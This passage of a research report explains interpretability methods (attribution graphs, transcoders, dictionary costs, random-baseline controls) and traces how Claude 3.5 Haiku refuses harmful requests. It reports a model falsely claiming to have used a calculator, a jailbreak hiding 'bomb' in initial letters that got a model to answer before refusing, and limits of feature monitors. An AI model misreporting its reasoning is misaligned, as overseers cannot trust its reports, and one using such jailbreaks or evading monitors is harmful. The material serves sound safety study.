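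To study a particular prompt, the researchers correct these errors. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalization steps, and hold both fixed. They also add an error node at each layer and token, containing whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly. This match is not evidence of a good explanation, because the error nodes would guarantee it even if the transcoder were useless.

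With attention and normalization fixed, a feature's total input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. The feature stays silent unless this total exceeds its activation threshold. The contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is the activation of *s* times the weight of all the direct paths between them:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets input from a "Texas" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.6, from a "capital" feature with activation 1 and weight 0.5, and from an error node that contributes 0.3. Its total input is 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 2.0, so 60% comes from "Texas", 25% from "capital" and 15% from the error node, which nobody has interpreted. An attribution graph contains all such contributions for a prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

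Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of input that comes from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on the nodes that matter most to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node. On one prompt, the graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement. With per-layer transcoders, completeness was almost the same (0.78), but replacement fell to 0.37.

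The gap makes sense because errors compound along a path. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If the transcoder explains 80% of the input at each step, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.8^2.3, or about 60%. At 78% per step, a path of 3.7 steps keeps about 40%. These rough estimates are close to the two replacement scores and suggest that an explanation with many steps needs much better transcoders than one with few.

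Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune the nodes and connections that have little influence on the output. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, they report four versions:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

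They then group features by hand. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group if the acronym depends only on the word starting with D. They also tried automatic grouping methods, but none was good enough for every case. The published diagrams usually show only the most interesting groups. The researchers deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour these groups explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts such as "this is a maths problem".

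Finally, they test the graph by intervening in the original model, usually by clamping a group of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. They typically try several layers and use the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier to confirm a predicted connection. Across many pairs of features, the influence the graph assigned to a connection had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the earlier feature. One layer after a change, the local replacement model's response was fairly similar to the original model's (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the two diverged considerably over further layers.

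Lindsey and colleagues used the method on a prompt that, much like the one about Kobe Bryant, required an intermediate fact. It asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas, one from Texas and "capital" to Austin, and a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". These tests are evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. The list of five features in Claude 3 Sonnet could not establish such a step.

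### A traced refusal

Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas. It will write an advertisement for either one alone, so it can't be refusing because of a single word. Lindsey and colleagues traced the "I" that begins the refusal and found roughly the following process:

1. Features for bleach, ammonia and cleaning lead to features for the dangers of mixing these chemicals.
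2. The danger features, together with features that mark the text as a request to an assistant, activate a group for harmful requests.
3. The harmful-request group activates features for refusing, and these promote "I" as the first word.

The graph also includes features for warning the user, which the assistant and refusal features inhibit. The researchers tested this account by suppressing three groups in turn. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports the results:

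| Features suppressed | Response |
|---|---|
| None | Refuses |
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | Writes the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Writes something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Human and assistant context | Gives an immediate warning |

In the last and most informative result, suppressing the context features leads to a warning because, according to the graph, those features inhibit the warning features. Someone who knew only the labels might expect the model to become less cautious once it no longer recognized a conversation with a user. The second and third rows separate knowledge of the danger from the response to a harmful request, much as Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

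This is much closer to a mechanism than the attribution score for Claude 3 Sonnet's harm feature, but it still concerns only one request. The interventions also pushed feature activations below zero, so they may exaggerate the normal role of a group of features, as the strong steering of Claude 3 Sonnet may have done.

The researchers looked for a more general pattern by making graphs for 200 harmful prompts. Several dozen features consistently influenced the model's refusals and were strongly connected to one another. They fell loosely into several groups, which suggests that refusal is more complicated than a single yes-or-no direction. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail and assassination, fed into the general harmful-request features. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features, so the model may first learn about separate kinds of harm and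 connect them to refusal during later training.

A jailbreak in the same study shows how the method can fail on this subject. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of an odd phrase and asked how to make one. The model spelled out the word, gave some information, and refused only after finishing its first sentence. The graphs showed that it had assembled the word in pieces, with no bomb feature influencing the result. They could not show why the model failed to refuse once it had written the word, because they include only active features and the question was about inactive ones.

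Features for the start of a new sentence seemed to help the model switch from complying to refusing. When Lindsey and colleagues set these features to zero and kept attention fixed, as in the graph, the model mostly refused straight away. When they let attention respond to the change, as it would in a normal run, the model kept complying instead.

### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the rate is hard to quantify, and it depends on which prompts they chose and what they counted as insight. The examples they published are successes, which they describe as existence proofs. Even in those cases, they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

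Some of the failures come from holding attention fixed. In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option, but it did not show how the model identified that option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say the graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

Error nodes can also hide the important part of a computation. The model refused an oddly spelled request for software that searches for passwords, but almost every node on the misspelled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal. This is a serious limitation for safety work, since jailbreaks often use text unlike anything in the transcoder's training data. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a related result for circuits built from features and error nodes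 in the residual stream, where the features could not work alone because removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

A missing path is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the corresponding mechanism. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have used a calculator to find a cosine. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing. But Lindsey and colleagues concede that the model could have been doing a calculation that their method did not detect.

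### One prompt and all prompts

To turn a graph into a more general account, researchers have to separate the parts of a connection that stay the same from those that depend on the prompt *p*. For two features active on the same token, the direct contribution is

$$A_{s\to t}(p) = a_s(p)\,\left[\,V_{st} + \text{paths through attention on } p\,\right]$$

Only *V*ₛₜ is fixed by the weights. (With cross-layer features, it includes everything that *s* writes before *t* reads the stream.) The activation and the attention paths can both change from prompt to prompt, so the graph for one prompt might show a strong connection that is absent on most others.

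Ameisen and colleagues tried to find general connections by combining the fixed weights with data on which features are active together. Their formula is

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the average activation of *s*, with more weight on tokens where *t* is strongly active. If *V*ₛₜ is 0.4 and this average is 0.5, TWERA is 0.2. If the two features are never active together, TWERA is zero, so the formula removes connections that are purely interference.

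It can also remove real connections. Suppose that *s* strongly inhibits *t*, so that *t* is always inactive when *s* is active. The average is again zero, and the connection disappears even though it controls whether *t* fires. This kind of inhibition seems to help determine whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines for lack of knowledge. The model's "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them.

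The method works best when researchers can test every input in a small domain, such as the 10,000 addition problems *a* + *b* with both numbers from 0 to 99. For 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum, separately works out its last digit, and combines the two into 95. One feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Because Ameisen and colleagues could plot each feature over all 10,000 problems, they could describe exactly what it does on them. They had made numerous labelling mistakes when they looked only at example texts, and they expect this problem to be much worse for the many gradations of refusal.

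The same feature also fires when the text contains no explicit sum. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict 1995 as the year, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began. Suppressing the feature changed the prediction. So an account based on explicit sums can describe a real mechanism but miss some of its uses.

More specialised features cause the opposite difficulty. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that the model completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Different features did a similar job on different prompts. Researchers might miss what the graphs have in common if they compare them feature by feature, or overestimate it if they group features by hand.

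*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) suggests a way to extend a finding from a narrow case to a wider range of tasks. The researchers first studied how a model writes sentences of a requested length, and found a small circuit that counts down towards the end. They then searched, without labelled examples, for other places where the model uses the circuit. They found it in many different tasks, including some in which the model inferred the length from context. This shows that the circuit is general, but it doesn't show what else contributes to each task.

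### Circuits without transcoders

Transcoders take a lot of compute to train, and their errors limit every graph built from them. Researchers can avoid both problems by tracing circuits through the model's own neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison, neurons with their weaker activations set to zero did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder. But *ADAG* (2026) notes that Arora and colleagues traced neurons directly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found very similar two-step circuitry for the Dallas question. The path through Texas therefore doesn't seem to be an artefact of Anthropic's transcoders.

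*ADAG* also automates the step that Anthropic's researchers did by hand. It groups neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, then has a language model describe each group. In a test on questions about state capitals, it sorted the neurons into 64 groups. Automation makes the procedure easier to repeat on many prompts, though researchers still choose the number of groups.

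Gao's team at OpenAI got its very small circuits by changing the model instead of the method of analysis. In 2025 they trained transformers in which most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then removed as many parts as they could while keeping performance on a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the matching quotation mark. The remaining circuit was often small enough for a person to follow every connection. Interference is less of a problem in such a model, because two neurons with no connection cannot affect each other directly.

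These circuits come closer to complete explanations of their tasks than Anthropic's graphs do. They still work when the researchers disable the rest of the model, and the model fails at the task without them. But the models are small and less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and the method was hard to extend beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Another approach divides up the weights of an existing model. It writes a weight matrix *W* as a sum of simpler components:

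$$W = \sum_{c} P_c$$

Training is meant to find components, only a few of which matter on any one input. In an idealized case, one component might turn "Texas" into "Austin" and another "California" into "Sacramento". Removing the California component would not change the answer about Dallas. Each component is part of what the model does to its activations, whereas an autoencoder feature describes the activations. Researchers first tested the method on toy networks with known mechanisms, where they could check whether the components were right. The method may provide units that are part of the computation, but they would still need labels and tests, and attention would still determine how they combine on a given prompt.

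### Graphs after Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most researchers could not use the original method on Claude, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a library for making attribution graphs on models with public weights. Researchers have since adapted the approach to other kinds of model. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a transcoder for each layer and keeps the error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces features in FLUX.1, an image generator. Like Anthropic's method, it holds attention fixed for each prompt, which limits the range of its graphs in the same way.

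Long conversations are difficult for a method that gives every feature a separate node at every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) makes one graph for each turn. In one test, Claude wrote a system prompt with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions that each called for a different paragraph. Each question increased the share of attribution going to the right paragraph, compared with a neutral question, in all three designs the researchers tried. The graphs can therefore help locate a relevant instruction, at least when the instructions are clearly distinct, but averaging over a turn loses some detail about how the model uses that instruction.

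Researchers still have trouble tracing the models people actually use, because these models can lack public weights or suitable transcoders. *Risk and Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond to suicidal users, evaluated models that lacked one or the other, so the researchers built their graphs from 20 responses by three much smaller models. One of these, Qwen2.5-1.5B, had no transcoders either, so they traced its responses through a different model, Qwen3-1.7B. They describe the graphs as showing which concepts recur, not as causal mechanisms.

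## What it costs to analyse a frontier model

To trace a frontier model as Anthropic traced Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers first need dictionaries or transcoders for it. They then have to label the features and work out the connections between them.

### Why every feature costs something on every token

Fewer than 300 of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary are active on an average token. But nobody can tell which ones without computing the encoder's reading for every feature. Each reading is a dot product that takes *D* multiplications, one for each entry of the activation. For *F* features and *T* tokens, the encoder therefore performs

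$$F \times D \times T$$

multiplications, however few features turn out to be active. The decoder is much cheaper because it can skip inactive features. At 4,096 dimensions, 300 active features need about 1.2 million multiplications per token, while testing all 34 million takes about 139 billion.

Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust each weight. The encoder's forward pass takes 2*FD* operations per token, counting each multiplication and each addition as one operation. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a total of 10*FD* (4*FD* for encoding and decoding, and 6*FD* for the backward pass) for an autoencoder that does the full calculation for every feature. A sparse autoencoder can skip most of this work, since inactive features mostly need no adjustment. Gao and colleagues report that the encoder's forward pass dominates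 in their implementation, so their total should be closer to 2*FD*. A common rule of thumb for training neural networks gives 6*FD*.

### A worked example

Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the following inputs are assumptions:

- The language model has 100 billion parameters, 100 layers and 4,096 dimensions.
- The dictionary has 34 million features and trains on 10 billion tokens, at 6*FD* operations per token.
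- Training the language model took 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is roughly what the research organisation Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4.
- One GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100.

A forward pass through a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, according to *PULSE* (2026), a study that uses features to choose examples for prompts. The 100-billion-parameter model therefore needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Testing the 34 million features at a single layer needs 2.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, about 40% more than running the whole model.

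| Dictionaries | Operations | Compared with training GPT-4 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 34 million features | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | 6,000 |
| 100 layers, 34 million features each | 8 × 10²³ | 4% | 600,000 |
| 100 layers, 34 billion features each | 8 × 10²⁶ | 40 times | 600 million |

At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the three rows cost about $12,000, $1.2 million and $1.2 billion. The first row could be anywhere from 3 × 10²¹ to 1.4 × 10²² operations, depending on how much of the backward pass the software can skip. The assumed width is low for a model of this size. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, has a width of 12,288 dimensions, which would triple every figure in the table.

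Templeton and colleagues similarly judged in 2024, without publishing a calculation, that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more compute than training the model. They called this untenable and said the field must find much more efficient algorithms.

Their judgement depends on the number of features, which they don't know. Dictionaries for all 100 layers would together cost as much as training the model if each had 850 million features, about 25 times the number in the example. If the true number is lower, a complete set would cost less than training. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggests that fully mapping the concepts in a frontier model may take billions or trillions of features, which would cost far more than training.

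The third row is probably too low, because it assumes that a dictionary with a thousand times as many features needs no more text. If a dictionary had a trillion features, with 300 active on each token, each feature would fire an average of three times over 10 billion tokens, which is too few for training to learn much about it. In the earlier example, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens required a dictionary with about a billion working features and 830 billion tokens of text. Training that dictionary would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations for a single layer, as much as training GPT-4.

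### Dividing a budget between features and text

Training compute grows with the number of features times the number of tokens, so a researcher with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger dictionary and more training text. Templeton and colleagues trained many small autoencoders to find the combination with the lowest loss at each budget. The best numbers of features and training steps both followed approximate power laws in the budget, with features growing somewhat faster. For example, with invented exponents of 0.55 for features and 0.45 for tokens, the best use of a budget 100 times larger would be about 13 times as many features and 8 times as many tokens.

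This split gives the lowest training loss, which is only a stand-in for what researchers want. Gao and colleagues object that comparing errors across sizes is not quite fair, because a larger dictionary has more features to choose from and can reach a low error more easily. They also trained autoencoders until the error stopped improving. For GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65. Total compute then grows as the number of features to the power 1.65, so ten times as many features need about 45 times as much compute. By this rule, the dictionaries in the example would take as much compute to train as the model itself at only 7 times their original size. The number of tokens probably grows even faster for very large dictionaries, because otherwise the text available to train each feature would shrink towards nothing.

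For compute-limited training, Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the share of variance that a GPT-4 dictionary leaves unexplained, where *C* is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute:

$$0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

| Compute spent on one layer's dictionary | Unexplained variance according to the formula |
|---|---|
| 0.001% of pretraining | 24% |
| 0.04% | 20% |
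| 4% | 16% |
| 100% | 15% |

The formula comes from small runs, so the lower rows are extrapolations. They suggest that halving the part of the error above the 9% floor would take almost 4,000 times as much compute. That compute could still bring a large gain in rare concepts.

Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary for a new, larger model can't simply keep the old size.

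### What published dictionaries cost

Small dictionaries for small models are cheap enough for a university laboratory to train. Chanin trained 12 dictionaries on 300 million tokens each, and each took about three hours on one H100. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) trained 30 dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B in about 60 hours on two GPUs, using about 500 million tokens for each.

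Covering a whole model takes much more compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, covering every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the 27-billion-parameter one. The project used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. Google DeepMind (2024) also estimates that it used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, excluding some of the compute used to train that model.

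That share is well above the 4% for 100 layers in the worked example, even though Gemma Scope's dictionaries have only a little over 30 million features in total. One reason is that it is a share of the compute used to train a much smaller model, which took far less than GPT-4. Lieberum and colleagues also trained dictionaries at three places in each layer and at several levels of sparsity, and released over 2,000 in all. An analysis of a frontier model might need the same variety, which the worked example leaves out.

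Computing time grows with dictionary size. In their timing figures, eight of Google's TPU chips processed a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about a day. A dictionary with 34 million features is 256 times as large, so the same work would take the eight chips about 260 days, if it fitted in their memory.

Storage is another large expense. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk so they could train many dictionaries on the same data. For Gemma 2 9B, activations for 8 billion tokens took up about 100 tebibytes for each place in the model. They calculate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model to regenerate them. Generating activations during training makes more sense if disk space is limited or the training settings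 are already known.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as the original Gemma Scope, and training more than a trillion parameters. It covers Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Cross-layer transcoders, the kind Anthropic used for its attribution graphs, are harder to scale because each feature can write to every later layer. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers. Compute grows the same way in a simple implementation, but roughly linearly if the code skips inactive features. In a 100-layer model, an average feature would write to about 50 layers. With 30 million features and 4,096 dimensions, the decoder would have about 6 trillion weights, about 60 times as many as the language model in the worked example.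 McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

There is little published evidence on cost for the largest models. The number of features multiplied by the number of tokens was about twice as large for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary as in the worked example. In 2026, Anthropic used dictionary features to monitor Claude Mythos Preview, so at least one company uses them on its most capable models, but this doesn't show how much of those models the dictionaries cover.

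### Labelling and tracing

The features in a trained dictionary still need labels. Suppose each label takes one call to a 100-billion-parameter language model, with 2,000 tokens of examples as input and 100 tokens of output. Labelling the roughly 12 million working features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would take 25 billion tokens and about 5 × 10²¹ operations, over half the compute assumed for training the dictionary. At $1 per million tokens, labelling would cost $25,000 for one layer.

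Checking the labels costs more. Gao and colleagues found that checking them thoroughly, by having GPT-4 predict each feature's activity, was extremely expensive, so they used a much cheaper method that describes a feature as a set of short word patterns.

The researchers also tested how much these cheap descriptions captured. In GPT-2 small, they replaced every feature's real activation with the value its description predicted and let the model continue. At best, the model predicted text better than a baseline that uses only the preceding token, but the replacement lost most of what the dictionary had reconstructed. Cheap descriptions can therefore leave much of a model's behaviour unexplained even when every feature has one.

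People could not check every feature by hand. At one minute per feature, checking the 12 million features in a single layer would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work.

The work of tracing is even harder to spread over many uses, because an attribution graph describes the model's computation on only one prompt. If an expert needs three hours to group the features in a graph, interpret it and test it, a study of 10,000 prompts would take 30,000 hours, or 15 working years. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of their graphs give a satisfying explanation. At that rate, each explanation would take about 12 hours. Automatic grouping could greatly reduce the time, but someone would still have to check the groups.

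Templeton and colleagues expect the number of features and circuits to remain a problem even if dictionaries improve. They see automation as one possible remedy, and they also hope that features have some larger structure that would let researchers describe many of them at once.

Much of the work must also be repeated for each new model. Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet eleven weeks after releasing the model, and its graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku after about five months. These gaps don't measure the work involved, but if mapping a model takes months, its developer may already be replacing it by the time the map is finished.

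### Who can do the work

Training a dictionary requires access to the model's activations, and usually only the developer of a proprietary model can provide it. Lieberum and colleagues note that this makes it hard for other researchers to build on the dictionaries for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. They released Gemma Scope partly because the cost of a full set of dictionaries had kept ambitious research mostly inside companies.

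Analysing a frontier model takes a lot of computing hardware as well as access to the weights. The encoder and decoder in the worked example have about 280 billion weights in total, almost three times as many as the language model. At four bytes each, they fill 1.1 terabytes, which is more than any single GPU can hold, and training needs several times that for gradients and other records. Gao and colleagues split their GPT-4 dictionary into 512 parts, and say that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at the largest scales. Even OpenAI did not have enough compute to keep training this dictionary to the point where its error stopped improving.

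An outside group with the engineering skill to train one large dictionary could therefore probably pay for the GPU time, if the model's weights were public. Most groups could not afford to train dictionaries for every layer.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary has to be trained only once and yields millions of features. Finding the relevant ones for a new question often takes only a few prompts, whereas a linear probe needs new labelled examples for each concept. *PULSE*, for example, used existing dictionaries and ran each experiment on a single GPU. Computing the features for about 2,000 examples with Gemma 2 2B took two to five minutes.

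This is a good reply when the aim is to find features for many concepts in one model. It is weaker for a systematic map, because researchers have to repeat the tracing for new prompts and train a new dictionary for each new model.

Fine-tuning an existing dictionary can save some work when two models are closely related. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the dictionaries for the original versions and trained them further on the chat models' own conversations. They also built their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, and the feature directions stayed fairly close to their starting points. But a model trained from scratch has its own directions, so an old dictionary would help much less. Even with related models, researchers would have to check that the fine-tuned dictionary had gained features for whatever the newer model had learned, such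 as new forms of refusal.

The encoder accounts for most of the compute. To reduce it, Templeton et al. and Gao et al. both suggest a mixture of experts, which would divide the features into groups and test only some of them on each token. With 34 million features in 1,000 groups, a small network could choose one group with 1,000 dot products and then test the 34,000 features in it. This is nearly 1,000 times less work than testing them all. If the same reduction held for much larger dictionaries, the third row of the cost table would fall from 40 times GPT-4's training compute to about 4% of it.

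Saving compute this way could reduce sensitivity, since a feature can't fire if its group isn't chosen. If a chatbot gave a patient a deceptive answer about a drug, the network might choose a group of medical features and never test the deception feature. Choosing several groups would make this less likely but take more compute. Templeton and colleagues also hope to learn rare features from less text, perhaps by using information on which parts of an activation affect the output.

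Other research suggests that better features may need an encoder that uses more compute. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill and Klindt, 2024) proves that the usual encoder can't always recover the best set of feature strengths, even when a slower method could. The earlier example of three concepts in a plane is a simple case of this. In the paper's experiments, mostly on small artificial datasets, more complex encoders did considerably better for a modest increase in compute.

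The method in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) searches for feature strengths separately for each activation. This makes dictionaries trained with different random seeds much more similar, but training takes more compute than it does for a standard autoencoder, and the search takes up about 69% of each training step. A researcher who wants units that don't depend on the seed may therefore have to accept a smaller dictionary.

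A dictionary restricted to one subject needs fewer features and less training text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained their medical dictionaries on 1/200 as many tokens as the worked example uses. With that many tokens, a dictionary of the same size and width as the example's would therefore take 1/200 of the compute to train, though it would cover only medicine.

Using neurons avoids the cost of training a dictionary. If Cammarata is right about neurons, a model with a million of them would need about two million descriptions, one for each pole of each neuron. That is a sixth of the number needed for Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary, which covers a single layer. Each description may cost more, however, since Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate every neuron. Attention heads would also need a separate account.

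Linear probes need even less computation. A probe at one layer takes 4,096 multiplications per token, so a company could run hundreds of them while its model serves users. A few hundred chosen features would take about the same amount of computation, because most designs let the company compute those features without the others. TopK is an exception, since whether a feature is active depends on the strength of all the others. Running the whole dictionary at one layer would more than double the computation for every token the model processes.

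## Tests that tell a demonstration from a systematic map

Putting more resources into a dictionary produces more features, but it may not bring researchers closer to a systematic map. Researchers can test a particular finding by repeating the analysis on an untrained model, or on one in which they have planted a flaw. They can also compare the analysis with a method that needs fewer resources, or use the finding to make predictions and count how many are wrong.

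### Models with random weights

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, so if its features receive labels as convincing as those from a trained model, a convincing label is poor evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on models from the open Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals, then trained TopK dictionaries on both the trained and randomized models.

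For 100 features from each dictionary, a language model wrote a label and used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. The score curves for the trained and randomized versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model overlapped. In another control, the trained model received a new random embedding for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

That last result suggests why the randomized models did so well. The word "small" has the same embedding every time it occurs, so it leaves a recognizable trace even in a network of random weights. Suppose the input is **x** = *D***z**, where **z** is a list of mostly zero feature strengths and the columns of *D* are the features' directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives

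$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\,\mathbf{z}$$

The directions have changed, but their strengths are exactly as sparse as before, so researchers can still use a dictionary to look for them. In toy experiments, random networks with a nonlinear step also seemed to preserve or increase sparsity. Heap and colleagues don't claim to know which effect explains their main result.

The features did differ in a way that the label scores missed. Let *p*ᵥ be the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *v*. The entropy of these shares measures how widely the feature's activity is spread over different tokens:

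$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one that fires equally on eight different words has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as we would expect if features there respond to more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, entropy was usually lower and did not rise in the same way. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and accurate labels.

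The random-weights control therefore undermines the average label score as evidence that a dictionary has found learned computation. As Heap and colleagues stress, it doesn't show that features from trained models are meaningless. It also doesn't undermine the steering experiments, because steering a feature can't make a model with random weights plan a lie.

The result also varies between models. The randomized versions of the smaller Pythia models had relatively low label scores, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear gap between trained and randomized one-layer models. In chess models, dictionaries recovered much more meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. Researchers therefore need to run the control on the kind of model they are studying.

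### Dictionaries with random directions

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model and randomized parts of the dictionary instead. They froze the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder weights in another. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

They tested how well a single feature could detect a concept, such as the sentiment of a text. They also tested whether exchanging feature values could edit one fact without changing others, for example by moving Paris to Japan while its people still speak French. The averages below are for BatchTopK dictionaries of about 74,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 2B:

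| Dictionary | Variance explained | Detection by one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Features that stayed near their random start had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, the trained dictionary was significantly better than random baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons for detection and 20 of 30 for editing. They conclude that random baselines match trained dictionaries, citing baseline scores of 0.69 for detection and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for trained dictionaries on both. Those two baseline scores come from different dictionaries, neither of which did well on both tests.

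The dictionary in the second row is also less random than it sounds. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. Let **r** be a feature's random starting direction and **c** the direction of a concept perpendicular to it, both of length 1. Training can then move the feature to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{c}$$

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. That leaves room for the feature to learn a good deal about it. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95 with the starting point, which lowers this maximum to about 0.31, detection fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. So the high scores don't depend much on the extra freedom.

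A mostly random dictionary might pass these tests for fairly ordinary reasons. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. The editing test also uses labelled examples to learn which features to exchange, so it can compensate for individually poor features. If someone searches a large dictionary for the feature that best detects deception, the best feature in a random dictionary might therefore do almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training random baselines alongside any new design. They present their findings as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

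### Simpler ways to do the same job

A feature can be real but unnecessary for the task researchers use it for. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared features with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from the automatic labels of Gemma Scope features. The methods that needed examples had 144 per concept, half of which expressed the concept.

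A language model judged each steered response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*), and was fluent (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, but a response with a zero on any of the three gets zero. This penalizes steering that forces a concept into the text and ruins the answer. The detection score is again the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it.

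| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Feature chosen using the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Choosing a feature with labelled examples, rather than by its own label, raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so much of the poor detection came from the features' labels. But a classifier that only counted words did almost as well, and the features that detected better were no better at steering.

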